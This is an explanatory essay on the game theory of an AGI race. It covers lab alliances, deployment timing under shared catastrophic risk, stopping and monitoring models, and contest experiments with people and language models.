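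A pact among AI laboratories would be at risk if one left and the rest kept cooperating half-heartedly. It would be safer if the remaining members could credibly threaten either to race separately or to run one well-organised project. Carrying out either threat would involve more racing than half-hearted cooperation, which might make governments reluctant to encourage such threats.

### What makes an alliance worth joining

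Allies can easily break a promise to divide the prize once their common rival has lost. Ke and colleagues cite a historian's account that Britain and France cooperated on economic matters for most of the First World War, then became the main competitors for compensation from Germany. Bloch reports that early research found that states honoured only 27 percent of their alliance commitments, though later work that accounted for the treaties' exact terms put the figure at about 75 percent. Those are mostly promises to support an ally in war, which may be easier or harder to keep than promises to share. If the two allies in the example had a 75 percent chance of dividing the prize peacefully and otherwise fought over it, each would expect 8.7, less than it could get alone.

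Alliances can also benefit their members if combined resources achieve more than the same resources do separately. In *On the Formation of Alliances in Conflict and Contests*, Skaperdas (1998) studied three players with fixed resources, so nobody can free-ride. Two of them ally only if the contest has such increasing returns. Suppose that each player has one unit of resources and Tullock's formula applies, so each would win a third of the time without an alliance. With *r* = 1, two allies beat the outsider two thirds of the time and then have an even chance against each other, so each still wins a third of the time. With *r* = 2, they beat the outsider 80 percent of the time and each wins 40 percent. With *r* = 0.5, each wins only 29 percent, so they would do better alone.

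Skaperdas finds that the weaker players tend to ally against the strongest. In Bloch's example, three players have resources of 6, 5 and 2, and *r* is 2. The strongest would win 55 percent of the time if all three competed separately. If the other two ally, its chance falls to 42 percent, while the middle player's rises from 38 to 50 percent. A decisive AI race might therefore lead trailing laboratories to ally. Pooling can also help when partners bring different resources that are more useful together, such as chips and researchers. Konrad's *Strategic aspects of fighting in alliances* lists such complementary efforts among the factors that shape alliances.

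*The alliance formation puzzle and capacity constraints* (Konrad and Kovenock, 2009) shows that limited budgets can also make an alliance worthwhile. Suppose three contestants compete in an all-pay auction for a prize worth 100, and the strongest can spend at most 30 and the other two at most 20 each. Without an alliance, the strongest can always outbid the others by spending just over 20, so it expects to gain 80 and they expect nothing. If the two pool their budgets, they can outbid it. Even if they then have to fight each other for the prize, with a fresh budget of 20 each, the limit on their spending means that each expects to gain 30 from that fight. They are therefore willing to pay slightly over 30 between them to beat the strongest, which leaves each of them with an expected gain of about 15 and the strongest with nothing.

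The budget limits give the allies a reason to ally by capping how much they can spend fighting each other. Without limits, an all-pay contest between equals would use up the whole prize, so they would gain nothing from an alliance. But this alliance raises average total spending from 20 to 70, because the strongest contestant now has a serious opponent and the allies usually go on to fight each other.

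Members also have less reason to free-ride if they cannot use their resources for anything else. In *Collective Action and Intra-group Conflict with Fixed Budgets* (Konrad and Morath, 2021), each member has a budget that it must use or lose, and the group often succeeds even though members can save their budgets for the fight among themselves over the prize. A public grant reserved for one joint AI project would have a similar effect.

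### Pooled AI projects

One proposed alliance of states is a US-led public-private partnership that would pool resources to build shared computing infrastructure for frontier AI. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues for it partly on grounds of cost. Frontier training has become too expensive for academic and open-source groups, and building the chip cluster typically costs about ten times as much as the training run. Even the leading AI companies have had to partner with large cloud providers.

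These costs are a reason to expect such an alliance to work. Half the money for a frontier cluster may buy less than half the chance of building AGI, so pooling could bring the increasing returns that Skaperdas's result requires. Whether the partnership would slow the race depends on what it replaced. If three allied states replaced their separate projects with one they controlled jointly, the effect would be the same as a merger. With one outside rival, a prize of 100 and *r* = 1, total spending would fall from 75 to 50. If none of the allies could have afforded to compete alone, the joint project would instead start a race, because the rival would otherwise have had no competitor. The proposal allows for both possibilities, since the partnership could replace national computing projects or add to them.

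The partners would also have to agree on what their AI should do. *Servant of Many Masters* (2017) warns that nations that cannot agree may prefer to build separate systems, which could start an arms race and leave each less time for safety. In contest terms, the allies anticipate a fight over the prize before they have won it. The paper recommends early work on AI designs that suit joint ownership. A design that reliably served all its owners would take the place of a treaty on dividing the prize, though each owner would have to trust that nobody could alter it later.

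Free-riding can also reduce safety work. If every member benefits when the joint system is safe, each has a reason to leave testing to the others. Members who wanted less racing but more safety could set each member's contribution to safety in the project's founding agreement and leave contributions to capabilities voluntary.

Laboratories that share resources might also reach AGI sooner. In Kapelko (2026), *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, two laboratories that share computing power, data and discoveries both become more valuable, so they deploy earlier and have less time for safety research. Kapelko proposes that an intermediary arrange such deals, charge a fee equal to the extra damage expected from each deal, and spend the money on safety research. Joining would be voluntary, but a laboratory that bypassed the intermediary would lose access to future deals.

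The fee could easily exceed what the laboratories gain from sharing. Suppose that sharing makes each laboratory 5 percent more valuable and that their values grow by 10 percent a year, so both deploy about six months sooner. If another year of safety research would raise the chance of safe deployment by 6 percentage points, Kapelko's formula sets the fee at about 6 percent of the damage from a catastrophe. If that damage is $10 trillion, the fee is about $600 billion. Two laboratories worth $1 trillion each would gain only $100 billion from the deal, so they would refuse.

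Refusing would be the right outcome for that deal, but it would leave the safety fund empty. In this example, laboratories would pay the full fee only if each laboratory were worth at least 60 percent of the damage from a catastrophe, however much they gained by sharing. Kapelko expects the gains to comfortably exceed the fee, which seems plausible only for fairly small disasters or for fees well below the damage they are meant to cover. The scheme also fails if the safety research it funds speeds up capabilities too much, and Kapelko proves that giving the intermediary more capacity does not help in this case.

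## When to deploy and when to stop

A laboratory that has built a powerful system must decide when to release it, and one that is still developing must decide when to stop. Economists study such choices with two timing games. In a *preemption game*, each player wants to move just before its rival. In a *war of attrition*, each player pays to stay in and wants its rival to quit first. Like a preemption game, Gan's contest over arrival dates rewards being early, but its laboratories fix their pace at the start and cannot react to each other.

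### Going first and quitting last

Suppose two laboratories have equally good systems that improve with more work. Releasing first is worth 5 for every month of work, up to 60 after a year, and releasing second is always worth 20. Each laboratory would like to release first after twelve months. But if one plans to do that, the other does better to release after eleven months and get 55 instead of 20. The one that planned on twelve months then prefers to release after ten, and so on down to month four, when releasing first is worth 20, the same as releasing second.

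Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, showed that the threat of preemption equalises the two firms' payoffs in this way, though the result does not extend to more than two firms. They also found that both firms can wait and adopt late if the gain from moving first is small enough. In the example, that would happen if a joint release after two years brought each laboratory 65, since going first never brings more than 60.

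Suppose two laboratories each pay 10 a month to stay in a race, and the one that outlasts the other wins a prize of 100. In the symmetric equilibrium, each must be indifferent between quitting now and staying a moment longer. Staying costs 10 a month and pays off only if the rival quits, so the rival must quit at a rate of 10/100, or 10 percent a month. In general, each player quits at a rate equal to its cost divided by the prize. Because either laboratory might quit, the race ends at a rate of 20 percent a month. It therefore lasts five months on average and costs each laboratory an average of 50, so their combined spending equals the prize on average.

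The war of attrition is closely related to the all-pay auction, in which equal bidders also spend the whole prize on average. The time a player is prepared to stay is its bid, and the longer bid wins. But the winner stops paying once the loser quits, so both pay the loser's bid. As a result, there is no limit on what a player might spend. Nobody bids more than 100 for a prize of 100 in an all-pay auction, but in this war of attrition each player spends more than 100 about 14 percent of the time. The war of attrition also has lopsided equilibria, in which one player quits at once because it expects the other to stay.

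### Deploying at a loss

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (December 2025, revised May 2026), by the financial economist David Tan, adds a shared catastrophe to a preemption game. Suppose deployment costs 10, and AGI is worth *V* to whoever deploys it first if it is safe, which has a probability *q* of 50 percent. If it is unsafe, each player loses 100 in a catastrophe, an expected loss of 50. The leader therefore expects 0.5*V* − 50 − 10, and the follower expects −50.

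A player's expected loss of 50 is the same whether it leads or follows, so it does not affect the choice between them. Leading is better when 0.5*V* exceeds the cost of 10, or when *V* is above 20. But deployment is profitable only when 0.5*V* exceeds 60, or when *V* is above 120. At a value of 60, for instance, the leader expects to lose 30 but deploys anyway because it would expect to lose 50 by following, even though no player would lose anything if nobody deployed.

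Tan calls the range from 20 to 120 the "suicide region". If each player lost 1,000 in a catastrophe, the range would run from 20 to 1,020, so a worse catastrophe makes deployment less profitable without delaying it. Firms in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also race when the expected value is negative.

Tan concludes that a limited disaster would not slow the race by itself, even if it convinced both sides that a catastrophe would be worse than they had thought. It might also convince them that AGI is less likely to be safe, which would have some effect. If *q* fell to 25 percent, players would deploy at a value of 40 instead of 20.

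Players who trust their own safety work more than their rival's are even more eager to deploy. If each thinks its own AGI has a 50 percent chance of being safe and its rival's only 40 percent, the expected loss from following is 60 instead of 50, and leading is better for any prize of positive value. With these beliefs, a worse catastrophe makes both players hurry more. Tan finds this reasoning in public statements by Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman.

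### Sharing the gains or charging the leader

One of Tan's remedies is to give the follower a share of the gains from a safe AGI. With a share of about 45 percent, players deploy only at a value of 220, where leader and follower both break even. A share of 20 percent achieves little, because players would deploy at 33. The worse the catastrophe, the closer the split must be to equal. If each player would lose 1,000 in a catastrophe, the follower would need 49.5 percent.

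The other remedy is a deposit that a developer pays into an escrow account or a catastrophe bond before deployment. The developer loses the deposit if it deploys without an independent safety certificate, whether or not anything goes wrong. A penalty imposed only after a catastrophe would be useless, because there might be nobody left to collect it.

According to Tan, the deposit should be twice one player's loss from a catastrophe, or 200 in the example, to raise the deployment value to 220. But Tan's formula assumes the developer loses its deposit only if the AGI turns out to be unsafe, which happens half the time. Under the rule as Tan describes it, a developer without a certificate always loses the deposit, so 100 would be enough. Tan accepts that no company or state could post either sum for a global catastrophe, but smaller deposits would still help. If the developer were certain to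 lose it, a deposit of 20 would raise the deployment value from 20 to 60.

### If the rival might wait

The catastrophe drops out of the decision only because each player assumes that if it waits, its rival will deploy just as soon and just as dangerously. If the rival would instead deploy with probability *w*, waiting costs 50*w* on average, and the player deploys only if *V* is above 120 − 100*w*. This threshold is 20 if the rival is certain to deploy, 70 if the chance is even, and 120 if the rival would also wait.

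When the catastrophe is very large, even slight doubt that the rival will deploy matters. If each player would lose 10,000 in a catastrophe and the rival were 90 percent likely to deploy, a player would wait until *V* reached 1,020. So the size of the catastrophe is irrelevant only when *w* is exactly 1.

The rival's timing matters too. Tan assumes that AGI becomes safer with more time for research, but compares leading and following at the same date. If the rival took another year and this raised *q* from 50 to 60 percent, the loss from waiting would fall from 50 to 40, and the deployment value would double from 20 to 40.

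Tan answers that the race is already under way, so a player should take its rival's acceleration as given. This is easier to accept for research than for deployment, which each side can still decide on separately. The table shows a player's best choice in the original example, depending on what it expects its rival to do.

| Value of a safe AGI | If the rival is about to deploy | If the rival would wait | Outcome |
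|---|---|---|---|
| Below 20 | Wait | Wait | Nobody deploys |
| 20 to 120 | Deploy | Wait | Both wait or both rush |
| 120 to 220 | Deploy | Deploy | Both rush and jointly lose |
| Above 220 | Deploy | Deploy | Both rush and jointly gain |

The second row is Tan's suicide region. Players there deploy at a loss only if they expect their rival to deploy. Both would wait if each could be sure that the other would.

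### Prisoner's dilemma or coordination problem

The third row is a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each player does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. The second row is a coordination problem, in which a player does best to race only if its rival races. Promises to hold back have no effect in the prisoner's dilemma, but in the coordination problem, players who believe each other's promises have no reason to break them.

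According to Abraham and colleagues, two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if each expects less harm than it would gain by accelerating alone, and they have a coordination problem if each expects more. In the earlier example, that gain was 12.

The 2026 forum post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* applies the same reasoning to the choice between building superintelligence and pausing. A country whose rival has paused gains by building only if the risk of doom is low enough. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the risk must be below 10 percent. This limit does not depend on how bad losing the race would be, because a country cannot lose to a rival that has paused. One reader replied that the people in charge might value winning much more, since superintelligence could save them from dying of old age. If they thought winning was as good as doom was bad, they would build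 at any risk below 50 percent.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) begins with a single-round prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China rather than a coordination problem. The dominant equilibrium is mutual sabotage, even though cooperation would bring the most economic growth.

Countries can escape a prisoner's dilemma if they see each other's choices and can respond. In the second version of the model by Abraham and colleagues, AGI may arrive in any round. Suppose the chance is 10 percent in each round and the expected harm from acceleration is 10. Suppose also that if one country accelerates, the other does so from the next round onwards. The first country then has an advantage for only one round. That advantage is worth 12 if AGI arrives in that round, so its expected value is 1.2. Because the country would also face the whole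 expected harm of 10, it holds back.

This restraint is fragile if faster development is profitable in itself. On average, nine rounds pass before AGI arrives. If acceleration earned each country an extra 1 in each round, breaking the agreement would bring 9 + 1.2 = 10.2, slightly more than the harm. Restraint also depends on each country noticing when the other speeds up, which is why Abraham and colleagues strongly emphasize verification.

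### How far two firms go before they stop

Fudenberg and Koh study two firms that advance at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. While the more advanced firm keeps advancing, it exposes both to the risk of a disaster that would end all their profits. Once both have stopped, the risk disappears and the profits continue.

In one example, a firm's progress increases its market by 30 percent a year. The firm also wins a larger share from its rival, which adds another 50 percent a year when the two firms are level. The risk of disaster starts at 20 percent a year and grows by 40 percent a year.

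After about 3.5 years the risk reaches 80 percent a year, which equals the most a firm can gain by pulling ahead. From then on, a firm would stop even if its rival had already stopped and could not catch up. Each firm therefore knows that if it stops, the other will too. Continuing together is worse than continuing alone, because the rival's progress cancels the market share gained. So if the firms see each other's decisions immediately, they stop by this point in every equilibrium.

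Fudenberg and Koh also prove that at least one firm goes at least as far as a monopolist would, meaning a firm whose rival never got started. In the example, that takes 1.9 years. A monopolist stops sooner because it already has most of the market and can win little more.

The chance of a disaster before the firms stop is 44 percent if they stop at the lower bound and 78 percent if they stop at the upper bound. With these numbers, there is an equilibrium in which both firms continue to the upper bound. If they could agree on a date, they would stop after one year, with a 22 percent chance of disaster, because their profits rise by only 30 percent a year when both advance. Seeing each other's decisions limits the race only very loosely.

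### When news of a stop travels slowly

A firm that stops without its rival noticing falls behind and remains exposed to the rival's risk. If firms take long enough to learn that a rival has stopped, racing until disaster strikes can be an equilibrium for both.

Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with a risk that stays at 100 percent a year. For a firm that earns 1 a year when it decides, stopping together is worth 10, racing until disaster is worth 1.2, and stopping while the rival never notices is worth 0.7. Because a joint stop is worth so much more, a firm will stop first even if its rival has only about a 5 percent chance of noticing before disaster. Racing forever is therefore an equilibrium only if the rival would take more than 15 years on average to notice. If the risk is 60 percent a year, the threshold falls to 7 years. Firms have less to fear from continuing a less dangerous race,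 so rivals must notice a stop sooner to rule out racing forever.

With faster news, every equilibrium in this example ends with both firms stopping, but each would rather stop second and hold a lead until it learns that the other has stopped. This is a war of attrition with a small prize. When news is fast, the lead is worth about as much as each firm loses if both keep racing for one more reporting delay. Neither holds out for long, and the distance they overshoot shrinks roughly in proportion to the delay.

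### How much trust stopping takes

A firm may also doubt whether its rival would ever stop. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each firm might be of a type that races on whatever happens, and find three levels of trust. With the same numbers and an average reporting delay of two years:

| Chance that the rival is willing to stop | What two willing firms do |
|---|---|
| Below 9 percent | They race until disaster in every equilibrium |
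| 9 to 17 percent | They may stop at once or race until disaster |
| Above 17 percent | They may stop at once, and endless racing becomes less likely as trust grows |

If each firm thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the other is willing to stop, the probability that two willing firms race forever is at most 4 percent. The level of trust below which firms race in every equilibrium is low because the technology is so dangerous. With a one-year delay, it is 11 percent, but it rises to 25 percent if the risk is 60 percent a year.

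Faster news can rule out stopping, though even faster news can make it possible again. Suppose each firm gives the other about an 8 percent chance of being willing to stop. If news takes more than 2.3 years on average, both stopping at once is an equilibrium. If it takes between about 7 months and 2.3 years, they race in every equilibrium. If it takes less than about 7 months, stopping is possible again.

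Firms can stop in two ways, and faster news about whether a rival has stopped affects them differently. When both are supposed to stop on the same date, each is tempted to carry on until it has proof that the other stopped. If the rival does stop on time, a firm gets 10 by also stopping on time. If it waits for proof instead, it gets 5.5 when the news takes two years to arrive and 6.9 when it takes one. The shorter delay therefore leads more firms to wait, and if both wait, neither stops. When one firm stops first and hopes that the other will follow, faster news only helps, but when trust is this low, the news has to be very fast before a firm will take that risk. A monitoring scheme that was better than nothing but still slow could therefore undo an informal agreement to stop.

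### Pausing until safety catches up

In the models so far, stopping is permanent and ends the danger immediately. Fudenberg and Koh note that if existing systems stayed dangerous, a severe but steady risk would not end the race, because a firm that stopped would face the same risk as before. Their later paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, covers that case. In its model, firms can slow down, pause and resume. Risk depends on how far the leading firm's capabilities are ahead of safety research, which advances at its own steady speed.

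For example, suppose a firm's profits grow at 50 percent a year when it develops at full speed and its rival stands still, and at 25 percent when both develop at full speed. Safety research lets a firm develop at up to half of full speed without danger, but going faster carries a constant risk of disaster.

Two firms that keep to the safe pace give up half of their joint growth, or 12.5 percent a year. If the risk is lower than that, both firms race and prefer to, so they are not in a prisoner's dilemma. Everyone else loses, because the firms count only their own profits. If the risk is between 12.5 and 25 percent, racing and keeping to the safe pace are both equilibria, so the firms have a coordination problem. Above 25 percent, a leader would slow down for a while even against a rival that never did, so it is no longer an equilibrium for both to race. Faster safety research lowers both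 thresholds because firms then give up less growth by keeping to the safe pace. But if capabilities are already far ahead of safety, safety takes so long to catch up that the firms race anyway.

Secrecy matters most in the middle range. A laboratory can develop a model internally for months before anyone outside sees it, and by the time its rival responds, the laboratory has a lasting lead. The formula in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* gives the longest period of secrecy at which the firms can still keep to the safe pace. At a discount rate of 30 percent a year, that period is under 3 months if the risk is 13 percent a year, 14 months if it is 15 percent, and four and a half years if 20 percent.

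The paper suggests that laboratories could shorten this period by letting an outside evaluator such as METR track their internal research. Unlike in the model where firms are unsure of their rivals' preferences, earlier disclosure never makes restraint harder here, because each firm already knows that the other would rather keep to the safe pace than race.

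## How people behave in contest experiments

Economists have tested contest theory on paid volunteers, usually students, since the late 1980s. In a typical experiment, four people each receive 120 tokens, which they can later exchange for money. Each decides how many to spend competing for a prize of 120 tokens and keeps the rest. A computer then draws the winner, and each person's chance of winning equals their share of the total spending, as in a Tullock contest with *r* = 1. They usually play 20 or 30 rounds. Some experimenters keep the same opponents together throughout, while others reshuffle them after every round so that they cannot tacitly agree to spend less.

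### How far people overspend

Sheremeta (2013) reviewed 30 experiments of this kind in *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments*. In 28 of them, subjects spent significantly more than the equilibrium amount. The median excess was 72 percent. At that rate, two contestants for a prize of 100 would spend 43 each instead of 25, and four would spend 32 each instead of 19, for a total of 129, which is more than the prize. In several of the experiments, subjects lost money on average. For example, when Klaus Abbink and colleagues had pairs compete for 1,000 points, each person spent 513, although the equilibrium is 250.

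The excess grows with the number of contestants. The table shows the results of Wooyoung Lim and colleagues for a prize of 1,000, as reported by Sheremeta.

| Contestants | Equilibrium spending each | Actual spending each | Actual total as a share of the prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 250 | 325 | 65% |
| 4 | 188 | 302 | 121% |
| 9 | 99 | 326 | 293% |

In theory, each contestant spends less as rivals join, so going from nine contestants to two should make each remaining contestant spend much more and reduce total spending by 44 percent. In the experiment, each contestant spent the same amount whether there were two or nine, so the total was 78 percent lower with two. If AI laboratories behaved the same way, mergers would slow the race more than the theory predicts.

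Average effort is usually close to the equilibrium, rather than well above it, in experiments on tournaments where performance is effort plus luck and the best performance wins.

### All-pay auctions

*An experimental examination of rational rent-seeking* (Potters, de Vries and van Winden, 1998) compared a lottery with an all-pay auction. The researchers paired students at random in each of 30 rounds and gave each student 15 points to bid for a prize of 13. Every student had a table of expected earnings for each combination of bids.

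| | Equilibrium average bid | Actual, all rounds | Actual, last ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery (*r* = 1) | 3 | 5.05 | 4.50 |
| All-pay auction | 6 | 5.96 | 5.87 |

Average behavior in the all-pay auction almost exactly matched the theory. Two bids added up to more than the prize 38 percent of the time, compared with a predicted 39 percent. But individual students did not follow the equilibrium, which requires choosing every bid from 0 to 12 equally often. Statistical tests rejected this pattern for 43 of the 50 students.

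Sheremeta cites several other experimenters who found heavy overspending in all-pay auctions, including Uri Gneezy and Rann Smorodinsky, whose 2006 auctions had four to twelve bidders. The number of bidders may explain the difference. A confused student who picks any bid from 0 to 15 at random averages 7.5, not far above the equilibrium of 6 for two bidders. With twelve bidders, the equilibrium average is a twelfth of the prize, so the same confusion raises spending much further above equilibrium.

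The comparison between the two contests matters for AI because much of the theory depends on how decisive a contest is. In theory, switching from the lottery to the more decisive all-pay auction should have doubled the students' spending, but spending rose by only 18 percent over all rounds and 30 percent over the last ten. The increase was small mainly because the students already spent too much in the lottery.

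### Why people overspend

One explanation is that people enjoy winning. Sheremeta tested this in 2010 by having groups of four compete for 120 tokens in 30 rounds, then asking them to bid once more for a prize of zero. They knew they would have to pay their bids and the winner would get nothing. More than 40 percent still bid something, and they tended to have bid more for the real prize, although the correlation was only 0.31.

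Subjects in that experiment spent 34.1 tokens instead of 22.5. For the pleasure of winning to explain the whole excess, it would have to be worth about 62 tokens on top of the 120-token prize. The bids for nothing are not clear evidence that subjects enjoyed winning that much, because some may have felt that the experimenter expected a bid, and people who misunderstood the earlier rounds may have misunderstood this one too.

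Simple mistakes are another explanation. Someone who does not understand the game might bid anything from zero up to their whole endowment, so a larger endowment leaves more room to overspend. In 2011, Sheremeta ran a contest with a prize of 120 tokens and endowments of 60 or 40. The equilibrium bid was 22.5 in both cases, while bidding at random would average 30 with the larger endowment and 20 with the smaller. Subjects averaged 29.3 and 21.0. Joy of winning alone can hardly explain why subjects with the smaller endowment bid slightly less than the equilibrium. But a smaller endowment also makes people poorer, which could make them more careful even if they understand the game.

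Across the 30 experiments, overspending rises with the size of the endowment relative to the prize. *Overbidding And Heterogeneous Behavior In Contest Experiments*, a later comment with the same main title as Sheremeta's review, reanalyses the same data with a different statistical model. It finds support for overspending that rises and then levels off, as the mistakes explanation predicts, and also for overspending that rises and then falls.

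Mistakes are easy to make because they cost little. Suppose three contestants each spend the equilibrium amount of 18.75 on a prize of 100. A fourth who spends twice that amount expects to gain 2.5 instead of 6.25. A subject who sees only wins and losses would need many rounds to notice the difference. Wrong guesses about rivals explain less of the overspending. With two contestants, spending more than the equilibrium amount of 25 is never worthwhile, whatever the rival spends. With four, a subject who expected the others to spend very little could rationally exceed the equilibrium, but only by up to a third.

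Some people also care about doing better than their rivals. If two contestants cared only about how far ahead of the other they finished, each would spend 50 instead of 25 to compete for a prize of 100, because winning would both earn them the prize and keep it from the rival. Shakun Mago and colleagues estimated that 67 percent of their subjects cared about relative earnings and that 51 percent got some pleasure from winning itself.

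Misjudged probabilities are a weaker explanation for overspending. People tend to overrate small chances and underrate large ones. Sheremeta calculates that this would make people spend slightly more than the equilibrium amount in a contest of fifteen, but only about half of it in a contest of two. Yet average spending was above the equilibrium in every two-person experiment in the review.

### What reduces the overspending

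As people gain experience over the rounds, their spending usually falls slowly but doesn't reach the equilibrium, as in the lottery run by Potters and colleagues. People also spend less if they earned their endowment beforehand or receive it in small instalments. Pairs of people who decide together spend 25 percent less than individuals, perhaps because they catch each other's mistakes. But groups whose members each decide how much to contribute can still overspend, as the allies did in the earlier experiment by Ke and colleagues.

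People spend closer to the equilibrium when the prize is divided in proportion to spending than when one winner is drawn by lottery, although in theory both rules should lead to the same spending. This gives some reason to expect less racing if several companies share the AGI market than if one company takes it all. It does not show why people overspend, because dividing the prize removes two possible causes at once, confusion about the lottery and the pleasure of being the only winner.

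Letting contestants talk to each other has the largest effect in the review. When Timothy Cason and colleagues let two contestants communicate, the pair usually agreed to spend almost nothing. Erik Kimbrough and colleagues found that people often settled a contest by tossing a coin, even when one of them was stronger or the result of the toss was not binding.

Subjects also spend very different amounts, from almost nothing to several times the average, even though everyone in these contests has the same equilibrium bid. Those who dislike risk or losses spend less. In a model like Polborn's, where the most reckless developer determines the danger for everyone, this variation could matter more than the average.

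### People in a simulated AI race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play the game described earlier, in which two companies choose between safe steps and faster, unsafe ones. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. The winner received 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. Unsafe steps also earned more in each round, but the winner risked a setback that would wipe out everything they had earned. The chance of a setback was a set maximum multiplied by the share of the winner's steps that were unsafe. With a maximum of 60 percent, a winner who had chosen unsafe steps half the time had a 30 percent chance of losing everything.

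The maximum was 10, 60 or 90 percent. The table compares what each player could expect from two simple strategies with what participants did from the second round on.

| Maximum risk | Points if both always play safe | Points if both always play unsafe | Actual share of unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 56% |

At a 10 percent risk, two players who always play unsafe earn slightly more than two who always play safe. At 90 percent, two who always play unsafe lose nearly everything they could have earned, yet participants chose unsafe almost as often as at 10 percent. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be more careful at 90 percent than at 60, but found no difference. They had also expected people's willingness to gamble, measured beforehand, to predict unsafe choices, but it did not.

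Some unsafe play makes sense even at 90 percent risk. Against a rival who plays safe for nine rounds, a single unsafe step wins the whole prize with only a 10 percent risk of a setback. Fernández Domingos and Han also modeled a population that gradually copies successful strategies. The model predicts 2 percent unsafe play at the highest risk if success strongly affects which strategies spread. However, its four strategies do not include taking one unsafe step at the right moment. The model fits the data best when success has only a weak effect and people often change strategy at random.

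The best predictor of an unsafe choice was whether the rival had just made one. In one regression, a participant who would otherwise have chosen unsafe half the time did so about 70 percent of the time after the rival took an unsafe step. Part of this may reflect some pairs being more reckless throughout, rather than imitation. With such differences accounted for, the effect on a participant who had just played safe shrank by more than half and was no longer clearly different from zero.

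The evidence that falling behind drives unsafe development, as the paper's title claims, is weaker. Participants who were behind were more likely to play unsafe only if both players had just played safe, and that result was borderline statistically significant. Among participants who had just played unsafe, the estimates suggest that those who were behind were slightly less likely to do so again. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, and they warn against reading them as cause and effect.

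### Language models in the same race

In August 2026, *Humans Are More Diverse* put seven language models in this game, each playing against a copy of itself. Over the first five rounds, the share of unsafe choices ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, compared with 56 percent for people. The share was 22 percent for Claude Sonnet 5 and 33 percent for Claude Opus 5.

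GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average at 54 percent, but individual models behaved far more uniformly than people did. When the researchers sorted all the games into eleven typical patterns of play, the human games covered all eleven, while every game by Claude Opus 5 fell into two. It chose unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10 percent and almost never when it was 90 percent, whereas people's choices hardly changed.

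Instructions had an even larger effect. Describing the company's executive as very willing to take risks, instead of very cautious, raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. An AI system's behavior in a real race might therefore depend more on its owner's instructions than on its own tendencies.

These results may partly reflect confusion about the game. In a separate test, Qwen2.5-7B, a small model outside the seven, recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out the next state of the race correctly only 22 percent. Most of the seven are also small, cheap models, so they are a poor guide to what the strongest systems would do.

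### From the laboratory to boards and governments

Sheremeta treats it as an open question whether the pleasure of winning grows with the prize. If it is worth a fixed amount of money, it is too small to matter in a race for trillions of dollars. If it grows with the prize, it could raise AI laboratories' spending by half. It probably matters more to the individuals who decide than to their companies, since a chief executive may receive only a small part of the profit but most of the fame, and spends mainly other people's money. In experiments, people also spend more freely when the experimenter has given them the money.

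Companies racing to build AGI could easily make larger mistakes than students in contest experiments, even though boards should make fewer arithmetical mistakes and decide in groups. The students know exactly what the prize is worth and how spending affects their chances, and they can practise for 30 rounds. Nobody knows exactly what AGI is worth or how spending affects the chance of winning, and the race may happen only once. Companies might spend too little as well as too much.

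Contestants seem likely to care more about their relative position outside the laboratory. Experimental subjects are strangers competing for small sums, whereas rival governments may see each other's gains as a threat. This is a reason to expect rival countries to overspend more than rival companies whose shareholders mainly want profits.

The direction of an effect found in experiments probably carries over to the AGI race better than its size. Several experiments in Sheremeta's review support the discouragement effect more clearly than the evidence from golf does. How easily two participants agree to stop competing is a less reliable guide to the race, because AI labs and governments also have to check that the other side keeps the agreement.

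The AI race experiment leaves out shared catastrophe. Players who chose to be unsafe risked only their own earnings, and playing safe removed that risk completely, so participants had more reason to be careful than a government whose rival could also cause a disaster. But people who accept a 90 percent chance of losing £2 might take even a small chance of a real catastrophe much more seriously.
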